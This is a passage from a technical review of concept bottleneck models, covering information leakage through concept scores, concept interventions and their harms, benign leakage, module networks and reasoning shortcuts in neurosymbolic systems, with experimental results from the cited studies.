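The results on photographs are less informative. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed hardly any of the leak, so the 3.3-point drop in accuracy can't reflect the leak's full contribution. On the birds, the weak penalty didn't reduce task accuracy, while the strong one lowered it by 4.1 points and reduced average concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower task accuracy isn't a flaw in itself if concept accuracy holds up, because it means the model relies less on information outside the named concepts.

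*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* uses a kind of noise that takes less computation. Dropout switches off random units in a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so at prediction time, so repeated runs on one image give different answers. The method thresholds each run's concept predictions to 0 or 1 and averages them. On the parity task described earlier, but with 3s and 4s missing instead of 4s and 5s, soft scores gave 67.3% accuracy and the averaged hard scores gave 50.2%, which is no better than guessing. Averaging soft predictions instead still leaked, with 64.9% accuracy. On an artificial dataset where uncertainty about the concept helped predict the label, averaged hard scores reached 95.2% and a single thresholded prediction only 51.9%. Whether the 95.2% result is free of leakage depends on the definition, because the averaged score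 gives the label predictor far more information than the true concept would. The tests cover only small artificial datasets and handwritten digits.

### Swapping concept predictors

Leaked information might travel in a private code that arises by chance in one concept predictor and that only its own label predictor has learned to use. If so, mixing the parts of several models should disrupt it. An informal, unreviewed experiment tested this on the bird photographs. Two joint models were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained image network, and then, for half of the training examples, each label predictor received the other model's concept scores. The experiment used the noisy per-image concept labels, without the majority vote. With these labels, joint models named about 70% of the birds correctly and sequential models about 40%, so there was plenty of extra information to disrupt.

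The swap hardly affected the loss or the accuracy. The two models had already learned to encode the extra information in much the same way and at the same speed, so each label predictor worked well with the other model's scores. Adding dropout to one model weakened the match somewhat, and giving the models different values of λ weakened it a good deal. Training with mismatched pairs still brought no benefit. The resulting models had the same trade-off between accuracy with predicted concepts and accuracy with true ones as ordinary joint models. In 82% to 98% of cases, a small classifier could tell which of two models had produced a list of scores, so a label predictor could learn a separate code for each model.

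The shared starting point probably explains much of this. When the author trained the image networks from scratch, the models could no longer use each other's scores, although they were also far less accurate. The experiment covers one dataset and mainly one architecture, and its results come largely from graphs of individual runs. Still, it gives a reason to doubt remedies that assume each model leaks in its own way. The joint models' scores also differed most from the sequential model's for concepts that are nearly always absent or nearly always present, which suggests that the extra information collects in the scores of concepts that carry little information of their own.

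### Leaked gender cues

Blocking a leak is useful when the extra information concerns something the model should not use. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) studied gender in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using 20,792 photographs from ImSitu. Each shows a man or a woman doing one of 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling. GPT-3 wrote 1,976 concepts, mostly objects and places, and CLIP scored each photograph for them. In theory, a classifier that receives only the scores for "a stove" and "a kitchen" has no access to the person's face.

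Their measure of bias comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). An "attacker" model predicts the person's gender from the classifier's predicted activity alone. A second attacker predicts gender from the true activities, after the researchers randomly corrupt enough of them to match the classifier's performance. Bias amplification is the first attacker's accuracy minus the second's. Adversarial debiasing, in the table, trains the classifier to predict the activity while lowering the attacker's accuracy.

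| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.7% | 7.1 points |
| Classifier on the image embedding | 44.1% | 8.7 points |
| CBM | 41.5% | 8.2 points |
| CBM, strongest concepts only | 43.4% | 7.8 points |
| Classifier on the embedding, debiased | 42.8% | 7.2 points |
| CBM, strongest concepts only, debiased | 42.7% | 6.3 points |

The bottleneck alone reduced bias by only half a point and accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping only the strongest concept scores for each image and setting the rest to zero removed more bias and lost less accuracy. The unfiltered model evidently relied on many weak scores. It correctly labelled one picture of frying using 332 concepts, but labelled it "cooking" when Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25.

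A CBM trained to predict gender relied on "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also on "clay" and "a mat". The researchers also tried removing the 46 concepts that a language model rated as most gendered and retraining the classifier, but bias did not fall. When they instead set the same scores to zero at test time without retraining, bias fell by 0.3 points. This fits the geometry of random phrases, since the concept list is so long that deleting a few dozen leaves enough scores to reconstruct most of the image embedding, and a retrained classifier can recover the gender cues from those scores.

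Tong and colleagues infer leakage from this rather than measuring it in the concept scores. Some of the bias could pass through concepts that don't leak, for example if kitchens appear more often in photographs of women. The best model reduced bias amplification by 28% compared with the classifier on the embedding, but its debiasing step needed gender labels.

### What a drop in accuracy measures

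A remedy can lower accuracy without removing any information. Probabilities and logits carry the same information, but Koh and colleagues' bird model was less accurate with probabilities, probably because they made it harder to train. Sampling zeros and ones, adding noise and penalising scores also make training harder, so a drop of a few points in accuracy may have nothing to do with leakage.

Remedies can also raise accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalises the total information that the concepts carry about the image. With this penalty, a joint soft model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on the birds, and from 79.7% to 86.0% on aPY, a set of photographs labelled with attributes. On AwA2 the effects were small and mixed. The training objective also rewards information about the label, so the penalty mostly targets image details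 that don't help the task, and removing those can reduce overfitting. A leak that reveals the label can survive the penalty, so these gains don't show that leaked information is worthless.

The effect of hard concepts on accuracy on the birds varies accordingly. The autoregressive model was one point less accurate than the best joint soft model in Havasi and colleagues' experiments, but 5.3 points more accurate than the joint soft model in Galliamov and colleagues' experiments. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, two hard models trailed the soft one by 3 and 7 points. Differences in training account for too much of this range to estimate how much accuracy the leak adds. The drops of 70 points or more on MPI3D and Shapes3D can be attributed to the leak, because concept accuracy stayed perfect and two unrelated remedies produced the same result. On those datasets, the plain CBM's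 accuracy came mostly from information that its concepts did not contain.

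## Correcting concepts by hand, and the dispute over harmless leakage

Correcting a concept by hand replaces its score with the true value. This fixes the score if it was wrong, but it also removes any leaked information the score carried. Corrections should make the label predictor more accurate if it uses each concept in its ordinary sense, but they may help less, or even make its predictions worse, if it has learned to rely on the leaked information.

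### The first intervention experiments

On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with their recorded values. They ranked the ten concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved the grade on validation data, then corrected the test x-rays in that order. Correcting the first two lowered the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so the researchers suggested that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They said only careful studies with people could establish this.

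The benefit of correcting concepts depended on the training method. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint models, but with all ten concepts corrected it was the most accurate. A joint model with λ = 0.01, which put little weight on the concepts, got slightly worse when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values.

On the birds, Koh and colleagues corrected one property at a time in random order, and it took several corrections to produce a large gain. The independent model again benefited most. Only the joint model that passed on logits did not improve. A version that passed on probabilities did, although it started from a higher error. The researchers called the bird results optimistic because they had assumed that experts never misjudge a concept. Since all birds in a class share the same concept labels,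 correcting enough properties also nearly gives the label predictor the answer.

Margeloiu and colleagues took the weaker results of joint and sequential training as a sign that these models do not use concepts as intended. They suggested that independent training may be the only method that achieves all three aims of a CBM.

### Leakage or unfamiliar inputs

Koh and colleagues had a simpler explanation. An independent model's label predictor learns from true concept values, the same kind of input that corrections supply. In sequential and joint models, the label predictor learns from predicted scores, which are distributed differently from the true values, so a fully corrected list of concepts differs from its training input.

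A constructed example shows that correcting a concept by hand can make the prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose the true value for a bone spur is always 0 or 2, and the grade equals that value. A poorly trained concept predictor outputs 0.5 when the true value is 0 and 1.5 when it is 2. A label predictor trained on these scores learns to double the score and subtract 1, which gives the right grade every time. The score carries the same information as the true value, so nothing leaks. But if a radiologist enters the true value of 2, the model predicts a grade of 3, and if she enters 0, it predicts −1.

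*TRACE* (2026), a CBM for assessing how brain tumours respond to treatment, addresses this problem during training. It randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values and recomputes the concepts that follow from them by fixed rules. It also penalises differences between the predictions made with and without these replacements. Corrected concepts play a larger part as training goes on, so the label predictor is trained on them before a clinician enters any.

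The two explanations are hard to separate because leakage itself makes true values unfamiliar to the label predictor. If a model scores "red wing" 0.92 for one species and 0.97 for another, a correction changes both scores to 1. That value was rare in the label predictor's training, and the correction also removes the difference it used to distinguish the species. Training on a mixture of predicted and true concepts could help with either problem, since it makes true values more familiar and discourages the label predictor from depending on information that a correction would erase. An improvement after such training therefore doesn't show which problem the model had.

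On the bird data, Koh and colleagues kept each corrected logit within the range of its training values, yet the joint model still did not improve, so values outside that range can't be the whole explanation. But logits that are all near their extremes may still form an unusual combination, and the researchers suspected that their way of setting the logits contributed to the problem.

Another result fits neither explanation. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer label predictor for the x-rays with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, even in the independent model. That model can't have learned to use leaked information, and true concept values are not new to it. The linear and non-linear versions were about equally accurate before corrections, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why corrections helped the linear one less. The grade may depend on the concepts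 in a way that a weighted sum can't capture, and this limitation may only become visible once the larger errors in the concept scores are gone.

A poor response to corrections is therefore weak evidence of leakage on its own. It is stronger evidence when a separate measurement also indicates leakage. Parisini and colleagues, for example, compared pairs of models matched for accuracy, and the model with more leakage lost more accuracy when it received true concepts.

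Deliberately wrong corrections provide a further check. A label predictor that uses a concept as named should do better with right values and worse with wrong ones, while one that ignores the concept will barely change its prediction either way. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies this test to the bird data. Correct values helped a plain CBM most, a model called LDCBM almost as much, and a concept embedding model less. When all the values were wrong, LDCBM lost more accuracy than the embedding model. The researchers describe this as a measure of responsiveness, not a direct measure of leakage. The distinction matters because a model can respond strongly to its concepts and still use leaked information.

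### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Because real concept lists are usually incomplete, an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere. He divides the objections to leakage into three groups. He disputes the claims that it undermines corrections and that it makes models uninterpretable. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but regards learning misleading shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

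He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the model's representation of each concept i has a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual part Rᵢ that survives the correction. In a model with a side channel, the named score is the part that changes and the unlabelled units are the residual. With R for all the residuals together, C for the true concepts and Ĉ for the full representations, the conditions are:

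- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). For someone who knows the true concepts, the residual is about as informative about the label as the entire input.
- Localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where −i means every concept except i. The correctable part of a concept adds about as much information to the rest of the bottleneck as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In a constructed example, a risk score adds 1 point if a tumour is high-grade and 10 points if the cancer has spread. Grade is the only named concept, and spread is independent of it. If the model predicts the grade accurately and an unlabelled unit records whether the cancer has spread, both conditions hold. If the unlabelled unit also recorded the grade, the grade score would add no information and localisation would fail. The model could then compute the risk without the grade score, so correcting that score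 might have no effect.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It is the task loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value:

L_int = average of Ly(f(g(x | C := c)), y),

where g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck for input x after all the corrections. He proves that minimising this term maximises sufficiency, provided that corrections leave the residual unchanged and the label predictor is flexible enough. The lowest possible value of the loss is the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts and the residual,

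H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data determine H(Y|C), so the only way to lower the minimum is to put more of the missing information into R. He has no equally direct way to enforce localisation, but he expects it to arise because leaving a concept's information where corrections can reach it is simpler than copying it elsewhere. He acknowledges that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections will help, since that depends on how the label predictor uses the representation.

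An ordinary CBM has only one number per concept, and a correction overwrites it, so no residual information remains once every concept has been corrected. In that case, the loss L_int trains the label predictor on true concepts, as independent training does. The defence of benign leakage therefore mainly concerns models that keep extra information elsewhere, such as in a side channel or a concept embedding.

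### Results with all concepts corrected

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird dataset with only 22 of the 112 attributes. Several leaking models did not improve as he corrected their concepts, including a joint CBM with logits, a CBM with a side channel of 500 unlabelled units, and a concept embedding model trained without random corrections. With all 112 attributes, the same kinds of model improved, but less than an independent CBM, and the embedding model improved only slightly.

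Other leaking models responded well to corrections even with 22 attributes. They included concept embedding models that had received random corrections during training, which Espinosa Zarlenga regards as an indirect way of minimising L_int. When he added L_int to the training of the three unresponsive models, corrections began to help them too. The side-channel model was already far more accurate than the independent CBM before any corrections, and it stayed ahead. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 attributes corrected. It must have been using information from outside the named concepts, yet corrections still helped.

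He then applied L_int to an ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, he assigned 22 of its internal units to the 22 attributes and overwrote them with the true values. The trained network responded to corrections, and its own values for these units predicted the matching attributes with an average AUC of 0.81. The corrections supplied the true attribute values during training, so the network did not learn the attributes unaided. Still, the experiment shows that repeated corrections can tie a unit to a concept without a loss that trains the unit to predict it.

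The pattern held on four further tasks, with some qualifications. On one, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga had to switch off 75% of the side-channel units at random during training to keep the models from memorising images. Another used only 9 of the 85 attributes in the AwA2 animal dataset. Joint CBMs with ordinary scores and the extra loss were more accurate than independent CBMs before corrections, but their accuracy fell as he corrected more concepts. One would expect this if the scores themselves carry useful extra information and each correction erases some of it.

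These experiments refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections ineffective. They don't show that the two conditions for benign leakage explain why the corrections worked, because Espinosa Zarlenga did not measure the mutual information terms in the trained models.

### How a true value can make a prediction worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove that the two conditions are not enough. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

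η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average task loss after correcting the concepts in S, and R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. Corrections are harmful if η(S) is positive.

Their theorem states that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes as close to holding as one likes. The proof is a small example, which fits the risk score above:

1. Let C be 1 for a high-grade tumour and 0 for a low-grade one, and let U be 1 if the cancer has spread and 0 if not. All four combinations are equally likely. The true risk is Y = C + bU, where b is 10 in the constructed version.
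2. The concept predictor gets the grade wrong with a small probability p. Its output is Ĉ.
3. The unlabelled unit Z doesn't record the spread directly. It is 0 if Ĉ and U are equal, and 1 if they differ.
4. The label predictor compares Ĉ with Z to recover U, and then outputs Ĉ + bU. It always recovers U correctly, so a wrong grade shifts the prediction by only 1 point.
5. A doctor now corrects the grade, but Z stays as it was. In every case where the grade was wrong, comparing the corrected grade with Z gives the wrong value for U, and the prediction is off by b points.

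Suppose a tumour is high-grade and has not spread, but the model scores it as low-grade. Both Ĉ and U are 0, so Z is 0. The model predicts a risk of 0, and the true risk is 1. When the doctor changes the grade to 1, Z remains 0, so the label predictor treats U as 1 too and predicts a risk of 11. The doctor's change is correct, but it increases the error from 1 point to 10.

If the concept predictor is wrong 1% of the time and b = 10, the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. In general it rises from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. The shortfall in sufficiency is the entropy of an event with probability p. For p = 0.01 this is 0.056 of the 0.693 nats that a perfect residual would carry. The shortfall can be made as small as desired by reducing p, and a large enough b will still make the harm exceed any limit.

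Localisation holds in this example because the condition compares only amounts of information, not what the information is about. To someone who knows Z, the grade score supplies one bit about the risk, the same amount as the true grade would. But that bit reveals whether the cancer has spread, not its grade.

The theorem is a fair objection to the definition of benign leakage, which requires the conditions to hold only approximately. But the harm in the example is narrower than "arbitrarily large" might suggest, because correcting the grade makes existing errors bigger without creating new ones. The share of wrong predictions is p both before and after the correction. The example also does not show that the loss L_int fails. A unit that recorded U directly would reduce the error after corrections to zero, so training that fully minimised L_int would not settle on this Z. Experiments are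 needed to find out whether training gets that close in practice, and what happens when a person corrects only some of the concepts.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

People will rarely correct every concept. Skirzyński and colleagues account for the work of checking in one of their measures of a model's usefulness. They take the share of cases the model handles automatically and subtract the average share of concepts a person has to check. One of their tasks is to decide whether a completed Sudoku is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A model that handles 40% of the boards and needs an average of two checks per board saves about 33% of the work. If someone had to check all 27 concepts on every board, the model would save nothing.

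A partly corrected list of concepts can be less like the training data than either the original or the fully corrected list. If a model wrongly scores a bird's wing as black, and someone sets "red wing" to present without changing "black wing", the label predictor receives a combination it may never have seen in training, even if the concept set is complete. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting all the attributes of one property together, but concepts can also depend on each other across properties.

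L_int gives no direct protection here, since it only considers the state in which every concept is correct. Verghese and colleagues therefore propose a stricter requirement, monotonicity, under which correcting one more concept should never increase the loss, whichever concepts are already correct. Their additional training term is

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)),

where ℓ(S) is the task loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. The term is zero if the extra correction helps or makes no difference, and positive if it hurts. There are too many possible sets to check them all, so training samples a few random steps at a time. The researchers also prevent this term from changing the concept scores directly, because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the scores less accurate.

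They first tested both terms on artificial data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 unnamed ones. With only five concepts to correct, they could check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders in which to make them. Without either term, 84% of the orders were harmful at some point. With L_int, correcting all five concepts helped on average, but some partial corrections were still harmful. Adding L_mono as well reduced the largest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%. The harm after correcting all five concepts and the share of harmful orders were both greater when the label depended more on the unnamed concepts, but the largest harm from partial corrections was not.

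For the bird photographs, they used the per-image labels for all 312 attributes. They chose 80 sets of 50 attributes that differed in how well they predicted the species, and trained three side-channel models for each set. They then tested every model on the same 512 random orders of correction. Harm is the increase in cross-entropy loss, in nats.

- Correcting all 50 concepts in models trained without either term increased the loss by 0.0198 on average.
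- With L_int, correcting all 50 reduced the loss by 0.0019. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state, and the worst partial harm averaged 0.0054.
- With L_int and L_mono together, 51.4% of the orders passed through a harmful state, and the worst partial harm averaged 0.0004.

Task accuracy was about 78% with all three kinds of training. The improvement came with a drawback, since the concept scores were somewhat less accurate with either version of the new training than without it.

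The harm is smaller than the percentages suggest. Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if any state along it raised the average loss by more than 0.00000001 nats. An increase of 0.0054 nats lowers the probability the model gives the right species by about half a percent of its value, as a geometric average over the test images. The worst state might be more harmful, since 50 concepts allow about 10¹⁵ sets of corrections and the researchers tested only a small sample. Averages can also hide serious harm to individual cases, which matters to a doctor correcting one patient's record.

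Corrections helped just as little. A reduction of 0.0019 nats means that entering the true values of all 50 attributes raised the probability of the right species by about 0.2% of its value. The per-image attribute labels are noisy, which limits how much they can help. The models may also have relied mainly on the side channel, which had 32 units and drew on a strong pre-trained image network.

Low intervention harm is not enough to make a model correctable, because a label predictor that ignored its concepts completely would have no intervention harm and an L_mono of exactly zero. To rule this out, researchers also need to check that substituting true concept values improves the model's predictions, or that substituting deliberately wrong ones worsens them.

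### Leaked information on unfamiliar images

Extra information that survives corrections causes a different problem when the image is unusual. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added noise to the bird photographs and then corrected the concepts. Even with every concept corrected, concept embedding models were much less accurate on the noisy images than on the clean ones, while plain CBMs were equally accurate on both.

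The difference follows from how corrections work in the two designs. In a plain CBM, a correction replaces a score with a fixed value, so once every score has been corrected, the label predictor receives the same input from a noisy photograph as from a clean one. In an embedding model, a correction selects a vector that is still computed from the noisy image. The extra information that makes up for missing concepts on a clean image becomes misleading on a noisy one, and the person making corrections can't remove it.

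The researchers call this leakage poisoning, and describe a trade-off between accuracy when the concepts are incomplete and reliable corrections on unfamiliar inputs. They also propose a minimum standard, bounded intervenability, which requires that after someone corrects any subset of concepts, the model is at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that uses only those true values. For example, if two signs on an x-ray are enough to get 60% of diagnoses right, a model given the true values of both should get at least 60% right, even on poor x-rays.

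Their own model, MixCEM, represents each concept by fixed vectors plus a residual computed from the image. It multiplies the residual by 1 − H, where H is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.99, it keeps about 92% of the residual. At a probability of 0.6, it keeps only 3%. The researchers report that this improved accuracy after corrections, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The method depends on unfamiliar images producing uncertain concept predictions, which they observed with noisy images. If the model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, it keeps nearly all of the residual.

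Poisoning limits the case for benign leakage. Sufficiency requires information missing from the concepts to survive when someone corrects them. This lets a model stay accurate after corrections, but it also lets misleading information through when the image is unlike the training data.

### Whether leaking models are still interpretable

Margeloiu and colleagues compared how much each bird attribute influenced the predictions of different models. They measured each model's agreement with the true-concept predictor by R², which is 1 for a perfect match. R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. They concluded that the models used concept scores to carry information about the species instead of using them as intended.

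Espinosa Zarlenga made a similar comparison for his side-channel model and reached the opposite conclusion. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in the label predictor. The side-channel model shared an average of 4.31 of the five with an independent CBM, but only 2.01 when trained without L_int. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45. He asks why anyone should call the independent model interpretable but not the side-channel model, when both predict the concepts equally well and give the most weight to nearly the same ones. He argues that the general claim that leakage makes models less interpretable is unfalsifiable unless its proponents define interpretability.

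The two findings are compatible, since ordinary joint training and training with L_int can produce very different label predictors. But the largest weights don't reliably show how much a model relies on its side channel. Suppose a named concept can change the score for a species by 2 points, and each of 500 unlabelled units has a weight of 0.1. If the units vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √500, or about 2.2 points. Together they could affect the score as much as a leading concept, even though none of them would appear among the five largest weights.

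The claim becomes testable if we define a model as interpretable when someone who sees its concept scores can work out its prediction, an aim that Margeloiu and colleagues call predictability. Researchers can measure this by switching off a side channel and counting how many predictions change, as Debot and Marra did, or by trying to recover the predictions from the concept scores alone. By this standard, a model that depends on a side channel is less interpretable even if its leakage is benign.

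Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This confuses the prediction with the true label. Incomplete concepts can't fully account for a bird's species, but they fully account for a model's predictions if the model uses nothing else. Such a model may be wrong more often, but a person can see the reason for each answer, including the wrong ones.

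His argument that a partial explanation can still be useful is stronger. A doctor may prefer an accurate model whose concepts explain part of each prediction to a much less accurate one whose concepts explain all of it, especially if correcting the concepts reliably helps. The less accurate model would be preferable if the concepts were meant to keep something out of the decision, such as the gender cues in the photographs of everyday activities. A side channel that restores all the missing information about the label would also restore those cues wherever they help predict it.

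## Other imposed decompositions: module networks, auxiliary losses and rule-based hybrids

A concept bottleneck is one way to impose steps on a network. Designers also train networks to predict concepts alongside the label, build networks from modules with assigned tasks, or use written rules to derive the label from predicted concepts. Each method fixes part of the computation and leaves the rest to training, so a network can give correct answers without following the intended steps.

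### Concepts predicted alongside the label

The simplest method keeps an ordinary network, without a bottleneck, and adds an auxiliary loss for predicting the concepts. This loss pushes the activations of the last layer to be predictive of the concepts. Koh and colleagues trained such multitask networks as a baseline in 2020.

On the birds, the multitask network had the lowest error of all the models compared, misidentifying 16.2% of the photographs while the standard network misidentified 17.5%. On the x-rays, its error of 0.425 was between those of the standard network and the best CBMs. Concept labels may have helped the network learn useful features, but we can't tell from these figures whether it uses the concepts to predict the label.

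Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, one for whether the wings are red and one for whether the bird is a cardinal. The concept output depends on the first unit and the label output on the second. Both losses can be zero, yet changing the concept output from "red wings" to "no red wings" doesn't change the predicted species. In a real network, the two outputs may share many features, but the concept output is on a separate branch, so changing it can't change the label. The auxiliary loss therefore makes concepts available in the network without making the label depend on them.

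### Modules with assigned jobs

A neural module network turns each question or statement into a small program and runs it with trained modules. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

The "find" module should select every dog, "filter" should keep only the black ones, and "equal" should compare the two counts. Training usually supplies only the correct final answer, so it doesn't directly check whether each module performs its intended step.

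Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues checked this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), using NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence describes them correctly. They gave the network the correct program for each sentence, so mistakes in translating sentences into programs could not affect the result. An object detector proposed boxes in the photographs, and each module gave every box a probability of belonging to that module's output.

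For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. The researchers counted a proposed box as selected if its probability was above 0.5, and a selected box as correct if the area it shared with a drawn box was more than half of the total area the two covered. They calculated F1 scores from these counts. The best possible score was 0.89, because the detector did not always propose a suitable box.

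| Network | Accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, "find" | F1, "filter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, the underlying network, without modules | 71.7% | | | |
| Modules, flexible counting | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Modules, counting by addition | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Modules, graph-based counting | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph-based, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
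| Graph-based, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Graph-based, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The network with flexible counting was nearly as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules mostly selected the wrong objects. Its counting module received the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it could take over work meant for "find" and "filter". In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet "count" correctly output three.

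Counting by addition removes this option, because the module only adds up the probabilities from the previous step. But 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each then add up to one object. The graph-based version learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes, but it has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features.

Information about other steps can also reach a module through the words. LXMERT encodes each word in its context, so its vector for "car" in the phrase "red car" may also encode "red". The "find" module can then select only red cars, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove. This resembles inter-concept leakage, except that the extra information is in a module's input. To prevent it, Subramanian and colleagues computed each module's input from that module's words alone. In one example, "find[llamas]" had selected no llamas, presumably because its input also encoded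 "eating" from the phrase "eating llamas" in the sentence. When "llamas" was encoded alone, the module selected them correctly.

The other change was auxiliary supervision, in which the researchers first trained "find" and "filter" on a different dataset, with labels showing which boxes those modules should select. This raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. Combined with isolated words, it raised F1 to 0.47, but accuracy was 2.5 points below that of the network with flexible counting.

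A low F1 can mean that a module does the wrong job or does the right job badly. "Find" scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the dataset. The rise from 0.11 to 0.28 is the clearest evidence that jobs shifted between modules, because the researchers changed only the counting module.

### Supervised modules for text

Subramanian and colleagues also tested module networks on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages. Each module spreads probability over the words of the passage. The researchers took the negative natural logarithm of the total probability on each span that an annotator had marked as correct, then summed the results. Lower scores are better. A module that puts half of its probability on a single correct span scores 0.69, and one that puts 1% there scores 4.6.

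Without auxiliary supervision, the average score was 11.2 (lower is better) and the F1 of the final answers was 65.3%. Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates improved the average score to 6.5 and left F1 about the same, at 65.7%. The labels came from simple heuristics, not annotators. The general "find" module also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, although the auxiliary loss did not train it directly.

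Another experiment removed a module that extracts an answer directly from the passage, bypassing the intended steps much as a side channel does. In networks trained without correct programs, this improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced answer F1 from 63.5% to 60.8%.

A missing module can cause the same problem as a missing concept. To find the longest touchdown, the program should first find all touchdowns and then pick the one with the largest number. If there is no module for picking the largest number, "find" has to select the longest touchdown by itself. Subramanian and colleagues give this as the reason why a network without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4 instead of 6.5, where lower is better. It still did better than the full network without auxiliary supervision, which scored 11.2.

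Faithful modules generalised better in some tests but not in others. When the researchers trained a text network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, with similar splits for "greater than" and "less than", auxiliary supervision raised F1 from 32.3% to 78.3%. But on questions about photographs that required longer or differently combined programs, the least faithful network tended to do best. These results come from 2020 networks, and modules in stronger networks may perform their intended functions better. However, a module's function can still shift in any network whose training loss depends only on the final answer.

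### Concepts connected to the label by fixed rules

A designer can replace the second part of the network with a written rule, which cannot learn a hidden code. Systems that combine neural networks with logical rules are called neurosymbolic. In a driving task, for example, a network detects pedestrians and red lights, and the rule is to stop if either is present. The training data usually include the correct action but no concept labels, so only the rule ties the network's concepts to their intended meanings.

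This is often not enough. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a concept predictor that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. For example, a driving network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops whenever it should. But if someone reuses its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would ignore pedestrians too. The network's explanations would also be wrong. The review *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that the car would stop for a pedestrian and give a red light as its reason.

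The training objective explains why this happens. DeepProbLog, one of the standard neurosymbolic systems, calculates the probability of a label y for an image x as

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x),

where the sum runs over every list of concepts c from which the rule derives y. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits and the correct answer is 5. The system adds the probabilities of "2 and 3", "3 and 2", "1 and 4" and every other pair with that sum. The loss is −ln p(y|x), which is zero if any one of these pairs has a probability of 1. No term in the loss favours the pair in the pictures.

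### Four sums with three solutions

A small version of the addition task shows exactly which mistakes training allows. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, use only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6.

The same network classifies each picture separately, and a fixed rule adds the results. Let r(d) be the value the network gives to pictures of the digit d.

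1. The first sum requires r(0) + r(0) = 0, so r(0) = 0.
2. The second sum then requires r(1) = 1.
3. If r(2) = a, the third sum requires r(3) = 5 − a.
4. The fourth sum requires r(4) = 6 − a.
5. No value may be greater than 4, so a can only be 2, 3 or 4.

| | a = 2 (correct) | a = 3 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value given to a 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Value given to a 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Value given to a 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
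| Answer to 2 + 3, in training | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer to 2 + 4, in training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer to 3 + 4, not in training | 7 | 5 | 3 |

All three networks get every training sum right, but two of them are wrong about every 2, 3 and 4. If the network could also output the digits 5 to 9, there would be six solutions instead of three.

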